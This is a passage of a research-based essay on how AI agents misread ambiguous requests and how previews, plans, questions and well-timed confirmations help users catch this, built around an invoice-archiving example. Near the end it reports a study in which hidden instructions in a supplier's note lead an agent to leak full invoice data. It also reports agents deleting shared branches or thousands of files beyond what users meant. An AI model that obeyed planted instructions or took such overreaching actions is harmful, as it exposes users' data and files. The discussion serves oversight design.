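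Neither document gives a number for how sure a model should be before it acts. Anthropic generally prefers broad principles because a model that follows a specific rule too rigidly can go wrong in situations nobody anticipated. Anthropic concedes that specific rules make a model's behaviour easier to predict and test. The drawback of relying on judgement is that an instruction to ask about genuine ambiguity works only when the model detects the ambiguity. Huang and colleagues' results for missing constraints suggest that models often don't.

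### Too many questions or too few

People who want agents to ask less can point out that most short requests have an obvious meaning and that users delegate work so they can stop thinking about it. Horvitz warned against bothering users needlessly in 1999. Many questions also concern things the agent could look up or the user could easily change afterwards.

In Tang and colleagues' logs of coding sessions, misreadings caused by gaps in the instructions accounted for only about 12% of the episodes in which a developer pushed back. This suggests that asking about every such gap would have prevented at most those episodes. The agent would also have asked many questions in sessions that were going well.

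The argument for asking more is that the worst misreadings go unnoticed and are missing from the logs. Wen and colleagues' research agents, for example, rarely asked about missing details, and nothing in their citations showed that anything was wrong. Users can complain when an unnecessary question annoys them, but they can't complain about a missing question if they never learn that the agent misread them. A company that adjusts its agent according to complaints will therefore tend to make it ask too little.

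Both complaints can be true of the same agent, since it may ask which airline someone prefers and then open a folder it should have left alone. The evidence favours changing what agents ask about more than having them ask more often. Agents already ask about missing goals fairly often, and they could skip questions whose answers wouldn't change what they do. They seldom ask about constraints, where a mistake can be permanent and may not show in the finished work. Huang and colleagues recommend that harnesses let agents ask about constraints before taking any action that depends on the answer.

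How far to go in that direction depends on how much interruption people will tolerate, and the two studies with real users provide little evidence about that. Their participants extracted text from sample documents or recreated photographs, and a misreading couldn't have made any of them lose a file.

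## Preview the reading before acting on it

An agent can ask only about ambiguities it has noticed, but a preview lets the user object to something the agent never thought to ask about. How much a preview helps depends on its form. The table shows five ways to preview the invoice job when the agent has taken "old" to mean dated before this year.

| Form of preview | What the user sees | What it can hide |
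|---|---|---|
| Next action, highlighted in place | One invoice turns green | Where the job will stop |
| Procedure in plain words | "Move invoices dated before this year to your Archive folder" | Whether the date comes from the invoice or the file |
| Before-and-after pictures | An invoice in one folder, then in the other | Which other invoices will follow it |
| List of affected items | 180 file names | Files that ought to be on the list |
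| Plan of steps | "1. Find the old invoices. 2. Move them. 3. Report back." | What the agent means by "old" |

The plan in the last row repeats the user's word "old", so it doesn't reveal a misreading of that word. A user who means the paid invoices would approve the plan.

### Eager's green highlights

Eager looked for repetitive work in HyperCard, a Macintosh program for building stacks of on-screen cards. It ran all the time, so nobody had to start a recording. Cypher, in *Eager*, describes a user who is making a numbered list of the subjects of some messages. The user copies the first subject, goes to the list, types "1.", pastes the subject and moves on to the second message. Eager detected such a loop in three steps:

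1. After each action, it searched the history for a similar one. Two actions were similar if they applied the same command to objects that formed a pattern, such as Tuesday and Wednesday, or button 6 and button 7.
2. When it found a match, it assumed that the later action began the second round of a loop. Everything from the earlier action up to that point was the first round.
3. It compared each new action with its counterpart in the first round. If every pair fitted a pattern, an icon appeared on the screen.

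Eager's pattern matching allowed for imprecision. It recognised 50, 72 and 91 as steps of 20, give or take 2, so users didn't have to position objects exactly. It also used context. In the message example, the user copied words 2 to 3 of one line and words 2 to 5 of the next. Eager got the lines' lengths, three and five words, from HyperCard and inferred that the user wanted everything from the second word to the last.

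After the icon appeared, Eager highlighted in green whatever it predicted the user would select next. For example, when the user reached the third message, its subject turned green. If the user selected something else, Eager revised its program to fit. A user who was satisfied with the predictions could click the icon and have Eager finish the task.

Cypher chose this preview because a general rule is hard to explain, while users can easily see that button 3 has turned green after they pressed buttons 1 and 2. Checking the predictions also took no extra work, since users did it while continuing the task by hand.

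Seven people who had been told nothing about Eager each tried it on three tasks. They performed 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and Eager detected the pattern in all of those, even though people did them in different ways. Three participants clicked the icon as soon as it appeared, without following the green predictions. Three others first did several more steps by hand and worked out what the highlighting meant. One of them remarked, "It's almost as if it's suspecting what I want to do." The seventh participant never clicked the icon.

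All the participants were uneasy about giving up control when Eager took over. In response, Cypher made Eager save a copy of any stack it was about to change and added a mode in which it paused for approval before each action. Cypher also made Eager wait longer before offering help, because it had sometimes reacted to trivial patterns. Further studies were planned to test whether these changes worked and whether experienced users would still click without checking. Three of the seven participants had clicked immediately, so the preview gave them no protection, but the study was too small to show how common this is.

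Even an attentive user could not tell from the highlighting where Eager would stop. Eager highlights one action at a time, so the user can only tell two programs apart when their next actions differ. Suppose one program deletes every document in a folder and another deletes every document on the disk. Both could highlight the same documents until the folder was empty, and by then the user would have let Eager take over.

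Eager dealt with this by stopping at the end of the smallest structure it was working through, such as the current stack of cards. This default was cautious, but users couldn't see it in advance, and it was wrong for anyone who wanted to continue into the next stack. An agent could tell users beforehand where it will stop, for example, "I'll move 180 files and stop at the end of the Invoices folder."

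### Pictures and editable sentences

Pursuit, which Brad Myers's group built in 1993, automated work with files and displayed the whole program as a comic strip. For each operation, one picture showed the file icons before it and another showed them after. One program copied every file whose name ended in ".tex". A separate branch of its strip showed that if a copy failed because a file with the copy's name already existed, Pursuit would delete that file and try again. Users could also correct how Pursuit chose the files.

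In user studies, non-programmers found it easier to create correct programs with these pictures than with equivalent text, even when the programs included loops and conditions. This is only indirect evidence that pictures help people catch misreadings, because creating a program is a different task from spotting a mistake in one. Still, a picture of a file disappearing is probably harder to overlook than a phrase such as "replace if necessary".

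Other systems used words. CoScripter displayed its web macros as readable scripts, and Peridot turned each guess into a yes-or-no question. Marquise, another 1993 system from Myers's group, described the program in sentences and made each choice a button within the sentence. For the invoices, such a sentence might be "Move invoices that are [dated before this year] from [Invoices] to [my Archive]." Clicking the first button would offer "paid" and "untouched for a year" as alternatives.

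Unlike an ordinary sentence, the buttons show the user which parts of the reading were choices. But the developers struggled to write sentences that were readable and contained the right options. Changing one part could change the rest of the sentence, and users who wanted a very different behaviour often couldn't tell which button to click. A language model could write such sentences much more easily.

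### Point out unusual items and group similar ones

A list of affected items saves users from working out what a rule will do, but a long list is tedious to check. Find and replace has the same problem. Users can approve each match, which gets so boring that people start pressing Yes without thinking, or replace all the matches unseen. *Cluster-Based Find and Replace* (Miller and Marshall, 2004) gives examples of the resulting errors. A website that had apparently switched from TIFF to JPEG images mentioned "arjpgicial turf". A Danish software guide contained the word "stogard", probably because a translator had replaced "and" with the Danish "og" throughout, including in "standard".

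In 2001, Robert Miller and Brad Myers proposed outlier finding, a method that highlights the unusual items in a selection because those are more likely to be mistakes. It describes each item by true-or-false features, such as whether it comes just before a number or contains a capital letter. It gives the features different weights and looks for the items least like a typical one. Excel does something similar when it flags a formula that is inconsistent with its neighbours.

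Outlier finding could expose the misreading of "old" even if the agent never considered that the word might mean "paid". Suppose the agent acts on reading A (dated before this year) and the user meant B (paid). Of the 180 files the agent would move, 168 are paid and 12 are not. If the preview highlighted those 12, the user would see the problem immediately. The method wouldn't help with the paid invoices left behind, though, because they make up 27 of the 60 files that would stay in the folder, so a paid one isn't unusual there.

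Miller and Marshall grouped matches by almost the same method. Matches with identical features went into one group, which the user could replace all at once. They expected this to be faster and more accurate than ordinary find and replace. To test it, they gave 16 people four tasks, two with each interface. When someone said they had finished, the researchers checked the document and asked them to find and fix any remaining errors. The times are medians, in minutes and seconds, until the document was free of errors. The error rates are the share of people whose first finished version contained at least one error.

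| Task | Time, ordinary | Time, grouped | Error rate, ordinary | Error rate, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand "M" to "Monday", but only in exam dates | 8:29 | 2:58 | 71% | 13% |
| Turn stray question marks back into apostrophes or quotation marks | 4:27 | 10:05 | 25% | 38% |
| Remove the asterisk from "figure*", with some exceptions | 4:43 | 3:29 | 50% | 38% |
| Change "labor" to "labour", but not in "laboratory" | 4:57 | 5:21 | 63% | 63% |

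Grouping was significantly faster and more accurate on the first task, significantly slower on the second, and not significantly different on the others. The first task suited it because 97 matches formed only 11 groups. In the "labor" task, 54 matches formed 44 groups, so grouping could save little work. In the second task, people had to read the whole sentence to decide what a question mark stood for, but the groups showed too little of the text and the matches were hard to find in the document. The study shows that grouping can help a lot with the right material, but because each figure comes from only seven or eight people, it doesn't show how often grouping will help.

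Earlier prototypes described each group by its shared features, such as "just before Punctuation". Users found these descriptions unreadable and opened every group to check its contents anyway. Miller and Marshall concluded that the best description of a group is a list of its members. Users also ignored a button for dismissing a match. Some had no idea what it did, and others thought it might delete the text from the document.

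An agent that groups files should show the files themselves, along with whatever the user needs to judge them. The user can't tell from a name such as "invoice-0417.pdf" whether the customer has paid.

### Include the files that would stay behind

Miller and Marshall acknowledge that grouping the matches doesn't help with anything the search missed. They suggest searching more broadly to find these, but then the user has more to check.

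The same gap is serious for the invoices. If the agent previews ten random files out of the 180 it would move, there is a 51% chance that at least one of the 12 wrong ones is among them:

1 − (168/180 × 167/179 × … × 159/171) = 51%

Even if the preview included one of the 12 files the agent would wrongly move, the user would have to recognise the mistake. The preview can't show any of the 27 files wrongly left behind, because the agent samples only from the files it would move. The preview would need 39 random files for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 12. A list of the files that only one of A and B would move is also 39 files long, and it contains every mistake of both kinds.

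The agent doesn't know which reading the user meant, so it should list all 63 files on which the three readings disagree. It can sort them into six groups:

| Group | Files | What the agent would do under A |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier years, paid, opened in the past year | 18 | Move |
| Earlier years, unpaid, untouched for a year | 8 | Move |
| Earlier years, unpaid, opened in the past year | 4 | Move |
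| This year, paid, untouched for a year | 6 | Leave |
| This year, paid, opened in the past year | 21 | Leave |
| This year, unpaid, untouched for a year | 6 | Leave |

A user who meant the paid invoices would change the four middle rows. That corrects all 39 mistakes, and the user reviews six groups instead of 240 files.

The list shrinks if the agent misses a reading. If it had thought of A and C but not B, it would list 34 files, including only 10 of the 39 mistakes, though even those 10 might prompt the user to explain what "old" meant.

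Checking a sample of the files that would stay is useful here because it can reveal a misreading even if the agent has thought of only one reading. Under A, 60 files would stay, and 27 of those should have moved. Ten picked at random would include at least one mistake 99.9% of the time, because nearly half of the files left behind are mistakes. If 10,000 files stayed and 27 of them were mistakes, ten random files would include a mistake less than 3% of the time.

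### Invent cases that the folder doesn't contain

When the user wants a rule for the future, even a list of every file in the folder can miss the important case. Zhang, Lowmanstone and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Program Synthesis by Augmented Examples*, built a tool that makes up such cases. The user gives a few pieces of text that a pattern should accept or reject, and the tool proposes regular expressions that fit them. It then generates more examples in three ways:

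- It changes one character at a time in the user's own examples.
- It follows every path through the proposed pattern to find unusual inputs, such as an empty line.
- If the user is choosing between two patterns, it looks for text that one accepts and the other rejects.

In one example, a data scientist needs a pattern for phone numbers that may start with a plus sign. Two of the proposed patterns look almost the same, but only one accepts numbers with several plus signs. The tool generates such numbers, and the user sees at once which pattern is wrong. FlashProg's questions, by contrast, could only use cases from the user's own document.

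Twelve computer science students did one task with the full tool and another with a basic version. In the basic version, they could mark parts of a proposed pattern as right or wrong but had to think up any further examples themselves. All twelve succeeded with the full tool and only four with the basic one. With the full tool, the average time fell from 12.5 minutes to 7.3, counting failed attempts as 15 minutes, and confidence in the result rose from 3.5 to 7 on a seven-point scale.

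The generated examples don't account for all of the full tool's benefit, because it also let people mark which parts of their own examples the pattern should match exactly and which could vary. All twelve participants valued that feature. But seven of them used generated examples to correct the tool, so the examples did help. Four participants said it was hard to tell which examples to look at, and five wanted a small selection instead of the full set.

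An agent told to archive old invoices every month could invent an unpaid invoice dated 30 December and ask what should happen to it in January. Under reading A, the agent would archive it when it was only a few days old. A user who approved the rule in June might never have thought of that.

### Do plans help users catch misreadings?

Many agents now preview their work as a plan. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor have a plan mode, in which the programmer and the agent agree on a plan before the agent changes any code. In *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), a scientist and an agent write a plan in a shared document and carry out its steps together.

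Developers who use plans often say that planning prevents wasted work. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) asked for a plan first because the request was "relatively vague". In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), some developers had several agents work on a plan and used the agents' disagreements to find gaps, much as an agent can compare readings of "old". Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) planned to leave themselves less to review and repair later.

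These accounts show why developers like plans, but they don't measure the benefit. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) calls the effect of plan files on results the most pressing open question. It suggests comparing how often developers undo changes made with and without a plan.

In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that works with websites and files. It writes its plan in plain language and waits for the user to accept it. They hoped this would expose misunderstandings before the agent spent minutes or hours on the wrong task. For example, if the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, a user who knows that only the manufacturer sells it can change that step.

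Twelve people used the agent to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes from a website and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants often edited the plans, usually to add preferences. Several found the plans wordy, and one admitted to being "quite lenient on the plans" because the system was new to them.

Everyone in these sessions could review the plan first, but *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports wrong results in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza order, 5 of 10 at the recipes and 10 of 12 at the aquarium passes. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

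Many of these mistakes could not have appeared in a plan. In the recipe task, the agent often missed recipes further down the page because it didn't scroll. Other mistakes were too small for a plan to mention. In one session, the agent assumed the user didn't live in Washington State when it looked up aquarium prices. A step such as "find the ticket prices" would not have revealed this misreading. As Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out, a list detailed enough to reveal errors is too long to read comfortably, while a summary can hide them.

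A larger experiment tested what happens when the plan itself is faulty. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated tasks, such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card. Some could edit the agent's plan, while others had to accept it as written. The plans for three of the tasks contained faults.

Editing helped people fix faulty plans, but in some tasks it made the plan worse. It also didn't make people better at judging when to trust the agent, perhaps because the faulty plans sounded plausible. The experiment used GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than today's models. Plans also counted as faulty if they put two actions in one step, which is a formatting problem, not a misreading. The finding about trust depends less on the model, since better models also write more plausible plans.

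In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of reading a plan from that of answering questions. They built a plan mode for an agent in Excel that asked clarifying questions and then presented a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. If the user skipped a question, the agent made an assumption and stated it in the plan. The agent couldn't change the spreadsheet while planning.

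In the study, 24 people each did two similar tasks, one with plan mode and one without. The tasks included making a household budget and choosing a film from a large table. The researchers recorded what prompted each new requirement a participant mentioned.

| What prompted the requirement | With plan mode | Without plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the user volunteered it | 46% | 64% |
| A clarifying question | 37% | 1% |
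| Reading the plan | 7% | – |
| Seeing the agent's changes to the spreadsheet | 10% | 35% |

Plan mode brought out requirements earlier, but mostly through its questions. Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan, and only 2 edited it directly, although 14 said they liked being able to. People spent longer on the task with plan mode (10.4 minutes compared with 8.8) but took fewer turns to refine the spreadsheet afterwards (1.4 compared with 2.2). The finished spreadsheets were similar with and without plan mode.

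The 7% may understate what a plan can do on its own, because the questions came first and had already resolved many of the gaps. The tasks also had no single right answer, so Kumar and colleagues couldn't count the misreadings that people caught. The Magentic-UI study, which had no comparison group working without plans, couldn't count them either. In the evidence so far, people correct some plans but approve many others without changes, and a good question brings out more of what they want.

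A plan might work better if it described the result as well as the steps. *Plover* (2026) is an agent that operates software through its windows and buttons. In a six-person study for it, one participant found reviewing every step mentally demanding and suggested a preview of the expected outcome instead. For the invoices, the preview would list the 180 files that would end up in the archive and the 60 that would stay where they are.

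## Place confirmations where they will be read

A plan or a list of files protects users only if they read it before they approve. Peridot, Brad Myers's drawing tool, displayed a yes-or-no question about each of its guesses, and people tended to answer yes every time because they assumed the computer knew what it was doing. Peridot also didn't display the finished program, so they couldn't read it afterwards to find a wrong answer.

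Coding agents have brought this problem back on a larger scale. In its original default setting, Claude Code asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file, much like Eager's mode that paused before every action. A long session can produce hundreds of these permission requests.

### How quickly people stop reading

Psychologists call it habituation when people respond less to something they encounter repeatedly. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) used a brain scanner and an eye tracker to study people as they viewed computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Their attention to the warnings declined and only partly recovered overnight. Another scanner study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues), found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped dramatically after only the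 second exposure.

Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their own mobile devices. People heeded the warnings much less over time, but the decline was slower for those whose warnings kept changing appearance, such as by turning red or jiggling. A changing design may keep people looking at a prompt, but it doesn't help them judge a command they don't understand.

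People also habituate to prompts that differ in content. In one experiment that Vance and colleagues review, people saw the same message many times in quick succession before its text changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. In another, people remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk was different. Someone who has approved fifty harmless commands will probably approve the next one too.

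Anthropic's own figures fit this pattern. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone don't show that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so the rates don't show that users were content either. A tool should therefore not stop asking just because a user has approved many prompts in a row.

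In a test with 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt partway through a coding session displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people may be more careful with their own files, but the fall from 17% to 5% is what habituation would produce.

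People examine some confirmations more closely than others. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans appear less often and describe the work in words, which probably makes them easier to judge. But plans may also need changing more often than commands do, and users may reject a plan just to add a preference.

Many permission prompts are hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for permission. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

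Writing permission rules in advance doesn't necessarily work better than reviewing actions as they come up. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that people who reviewed actions as they came up let through 40.3% of the overreaching ones they saw. In the initial sample, people who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those reviewers. Only 16 people wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result is no reason to replace well-placed confirmations with rules.

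Approving actions one at a time can also fail to reveal that the agent has misread the request. Suppose the user with 240 invoices wanted the paid ones moved, but the agent asks permission to move each invoice dated before this year. Only 12 of its 180 prompts concern invoices that should stay, and it never asks about the paid invoices it wrongly leaves behind.

### From approving steps to interrupting

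Experienced users don't simply give up on supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience:

| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approved everything automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted Claude | 5% | About 9% |

Users who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run step in when they see something wrong. Users interrupted most often to provide missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases).

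Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The data support the claim about friction better than the claim about safety. The rising rate of interruptions suggests that people are watching, but it may also reflect experienced users taking on harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Nearly all of the use in the data was programming, where people can test the result.

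Interrupting also works only if the user is looking at the right moment and can see the mistake. The script that deleted 48,218 of a developer's live files took 103 seconds. A user who has to watch for mistakes can't do anything else in that time.

### How to work out when to check

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats the timing of confirmations as a scheduling problem. Stopping after every step wastes the user's time on checks, but if the agent stops only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

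The researchers first watched eight people supervise three commercial agents. The five tasks were planning a trip, filling an online shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Six said that being able to take control at any time still left them unsure when to look. Checking everything was no better, and one participant said that in that case "I'd rather do it myself."

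When something went wrong, people usually did four things:

1. They confirmed whether the final screen matched what they wanted.
2. They diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one.
3. They corrected the agent by explaining how to fix that step.
4. They waited while the agent redid the work from there.

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula for the expected time a task will take the user, including time spent waiting. Suppose the user has verified the first i steps and the agent will next stop for a check after step j. In a simplified form, with the same times for every step, the expected time is

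T(i, j) = c + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(i, m) × [(m − i) × d + k + (j − m + 1) × r + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, because any of them could be the first to go wrong. The terms are:

- c is the time the user needs to confirm whether the work so far is right.
- P(i, j) is the probability that all the steps from i + 1 to j are right. In that case the user only has V(j) left, the expected time for the rest of the task.
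- F(i, m) is the probability that step m is the first wrong one.
- (m − i) × d is the time needed to diagnose the problem, at d per step.
- k is the time needed to tell the agent how to correct it.
- (j − m + 1) × r is the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j.
- V(m − 1) is the expected time from the last correct step, since the agent may fail again.

V(i) is the smallest value of T(i, j) over all later steps j. It is zero once the user has verified the last step. The schedule doesn't depend on k, because someone has to correct every error no matter when it is found.

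The solution works backwards from the end, where there is always a check. Zhou and colleagues' example task has five steps with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and c, d and r are each one unit of time. All five steps succeed only 32% of the time, so a single check at the end would usually find a failure.

If the user has verified four steps, the only option is to check after the fifth. With k left out,

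V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4))

which gives V(4) = 1.53. If the user has verified three steps, a check after the fourth would lead to an expected time of 3.06, while waiting until the fifth leads to 2.39. The agent should therefore wait. Repeating the calculation back to the beginning gives the full schedule:

| Steps already verified | Next check | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|
| None | After step 2 | 7.51 |
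| 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |

The agent stops for confirmation after step 2. If both steps are right, it next stops at the end. If the user finds that step 2 was wrong, only step 1 counts as verified, and the next check comes after step 3. This schedule has an expected total of 7.5 units, compared with 9.7 for checking only at the end and 9.0 for checking every step. The early check is worthwhile because there is a 51% chance of an error by the end of step 2.

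A more reliable agent needs fewer checks. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule was to check after almost every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less, and only once, at the end, when each step succeeded 99% of the time.

### A test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules against a single check at the end. The 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that showed them prepared screenshots. Each participant did all three kinds of task with both methods, and the two versions of a task had an error at the same point. Each also did one trial without an error, so that they wouldn't expect one every time.

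| Task | Steps | Assumed success per step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 17.44% |
| Editing an image | 12 | 91% | 7.46% |
| Playing Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.64% |

On average, intermediate checks cut the time from 265 seconds to 229 (13.54%). People spent more time confirming overall, but less time diagnosing and waiting for the agent to redo its work. Each confirmation was 38% quicker because people had fewer steps to consider. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks and 7 preferred a single check at the end.

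Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. This is encouraging for catching misreadings, because an agent often settles on a reading before it does anything else. If it has misread "old", a check after the first few files could stop it from moving the rest.

But the saving in ordinary use is probably smaller than 13.54%. That figure comes from trials with a planted error, while the assumed success rates imply that about a third of runs would have no error, and extra checks would only add time to those runs. Current agents also fail less often than the simulated one.

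A more basic problem is that the formula assumes users will recognise a wrong result whenever the agent stops. The tasks in the test had clear right answers, such as the items on a shopping list. In the earlier eight-person study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Two were hotel bookings where it wasn't clear what counted as wrong, since a hotel might cost slightly more but have better transport nearby. In the other three, from Overcooked, people saw that something was wrong but couldn't find the first mistake.

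A misreading often doesn't show in the first few results. Suppose the user wanted the paid invoices moved, but the agent is moving invoices dated before this year. Of the first ten it moves, nine or ten will usually be paid, so the user could look at them, approve and let the agent carry on. A well-timed check is therefore useful only if it shows a case that reveals the misreading, such as one of the 12 unpaid invoices from before this year.

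### Stop before permanent or far-reaching actions

The formula measures only time, so it treats a deleted file and a wrong colour alike if they take equally long to fix. Zhou and colleagues suggest including money, risk and other consequences, and requiring a check before any high-stakes action, however reliable the agent is. An agent that uses the stakes to decide when to confirm stops before doing anything that is irreversible or affects other people. The ask-or-act rule leads to the same practice, since such mistakes are the hardest to put right.

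For the invoices, the agent could rename files or move them within the user's own folders without stopping. It would stop before deleting duplicates, e-mailing a customer or moving files to an archive on the shared drive.

Asking for confirmation only before irreversible actions could remove most prompts. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, only 0.8% of the actions taken through its developer interface appeared irreversible. At that rate, a job of 250 actions would produce two prompts on average. The 0.8% figure is approximate because Claude classified the actions, and some may have been tests.

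Claude Code's auto mode applies a version of this idea, although it usually blocks a risky action and lets the agent try another approach instead of asking the user. Since August 2026, it has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. The agent can freely read files and edit those in its project folder. A second AI model checks most other actions and blocks those that could, for example, destroy data, weaken security or interfere with other people's work. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

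Anthropic gives an example much like the invoices. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Auto mode would block this command because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

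The automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that human testers had seen. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that the check is better than asking for constant approvals but points out that it let the other 11% through. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user had said for consent. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" proposed code changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Recognising that an action is dangerous is apparently easier for a model than judging whether the user wanted it.

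Stakes are a good guide to how serious a mistake would be but not to how likely it is, so an agent that uses them to decide when to confirm can also fail to ask when it should. Moving the wrong 180 files to the user's own archive is easy to reverse, so the agent wouldn't stop to confirm, and the user might not notice the misreading for months.

### Pause when the user has a real choice

*Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that stops when several options fit the request. The researchers designed it for blind and low-vision people, who often can't see what an agent passes over on the screen. In a one-week field study, four people used an ordinary web agent for their everyday tasks. One asked it to buy the cheapest sparkling water. Several flavours had the same lowest price, and the agent picked one without mentioning the others.

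In 182 of the 484 tasks the agent reported as complete, it had made a choice that the request left open. In 107 of those, the user had left out a detail such as a travel date, and in the other 75, several options fitted equally well. In interviews, participants said they had almost never realised there was a choice. A confirmation at the end wouldn't have helped them much, because the cart did contain the cheapest sparkling water.

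Morae decides whether to pause at each step:

1. It identifies actions that have to come first, such as sorting the products by price.
2. It generates questions about possible ambiguities, such as whether several products fit the request, and answers them from what is on the page.
3. If it finds an ambiguity, it checks whether it has enough information for the user to make an informed choice. If not, it collects more before it pauses.

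It then presents a small form that lists the options and how they differ, for example in flavour and rating. Peridot's users could answer yes to every question, but someone who has to pick a flavour can't. That person could still pick the first option without reading the rest.

Peng and colleagues compared Morae with OpenAI's Operator, a web agent, on 256 tasks. Half of these required a pause.

| Measure | Morae | Operator |
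|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that required a pause | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Success on tasks that didn't | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| Share of pauses that were correct | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Share of necessary pauses it made | 69.8% | 59.1% |

Morae found more of the real choices, but about four in ten of its pauses were unnecessary or came too early, and it did worse on tasks with no choice to make. Morae ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and Operator dates from early 2025, so current agents may do better.

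Ten blind and low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and the agent Morae was built on. With Morae, they made more choices that matched their preferences (4.0 on average, compared with 3.0 with Operator) and completed more tasks (5.5 compared with 3.9), but took about 50% longer per task (129 seconds compared with 87). All ten preferred Morae. One participant wanted to set how often it paused, which seems sensible, since people who can follow the screen may want fewer pauses than people who can't.

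Morae's rule complements confirmation by stakes. It would make the agent stop to confirm what "old" means if the agent noticed that the word was ambiguous, even though moving the files is reversible. It wouldn't make the agent stop before an irreversible action that seemed to involve no choice.

### What a good confirmation contains

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the content of a confirmation matters. In its example, a user tells an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The request looks fine because the problem lies in how the agent made the file.

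They gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
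| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last prompt quoted the user's instructions, showed the exact file and recipient, and stated in a sentence or two that the file came from the full invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It also linked that statement to the steps behind it, but people still had to judge for themselves whether sending the file would break the instructions.

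Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The final drop, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could be due to chance, because the adjusted estimate ranges from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best prompt, participants let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they had good reason to stay alert because half of what they saw was unsafe. Someone who sees one unsafe request among hundreds of safe ones would probably miss more.

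The requests in this study were the work of an attacker, but the same information would help a user recognise a misreading. For the invoices, a prompt that asks "Allow access to the Archive folder?" is nearly useless. A better one would be:

"You asked me to move the old invoices to the archive. I'm about to move the 180 dated before this year to your own Archive folder. The other 60 will stay, including 27 that are paid. I won't delete anything, and you can reverse the move."

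The user's own words make it easy to compare the request with the agent's reading. Mentioning the 27 paid invoices helps a user who meant "paid" notice that something is wrong. The last sentence follows *Let the Agent Do It?*, which suggests that prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action.

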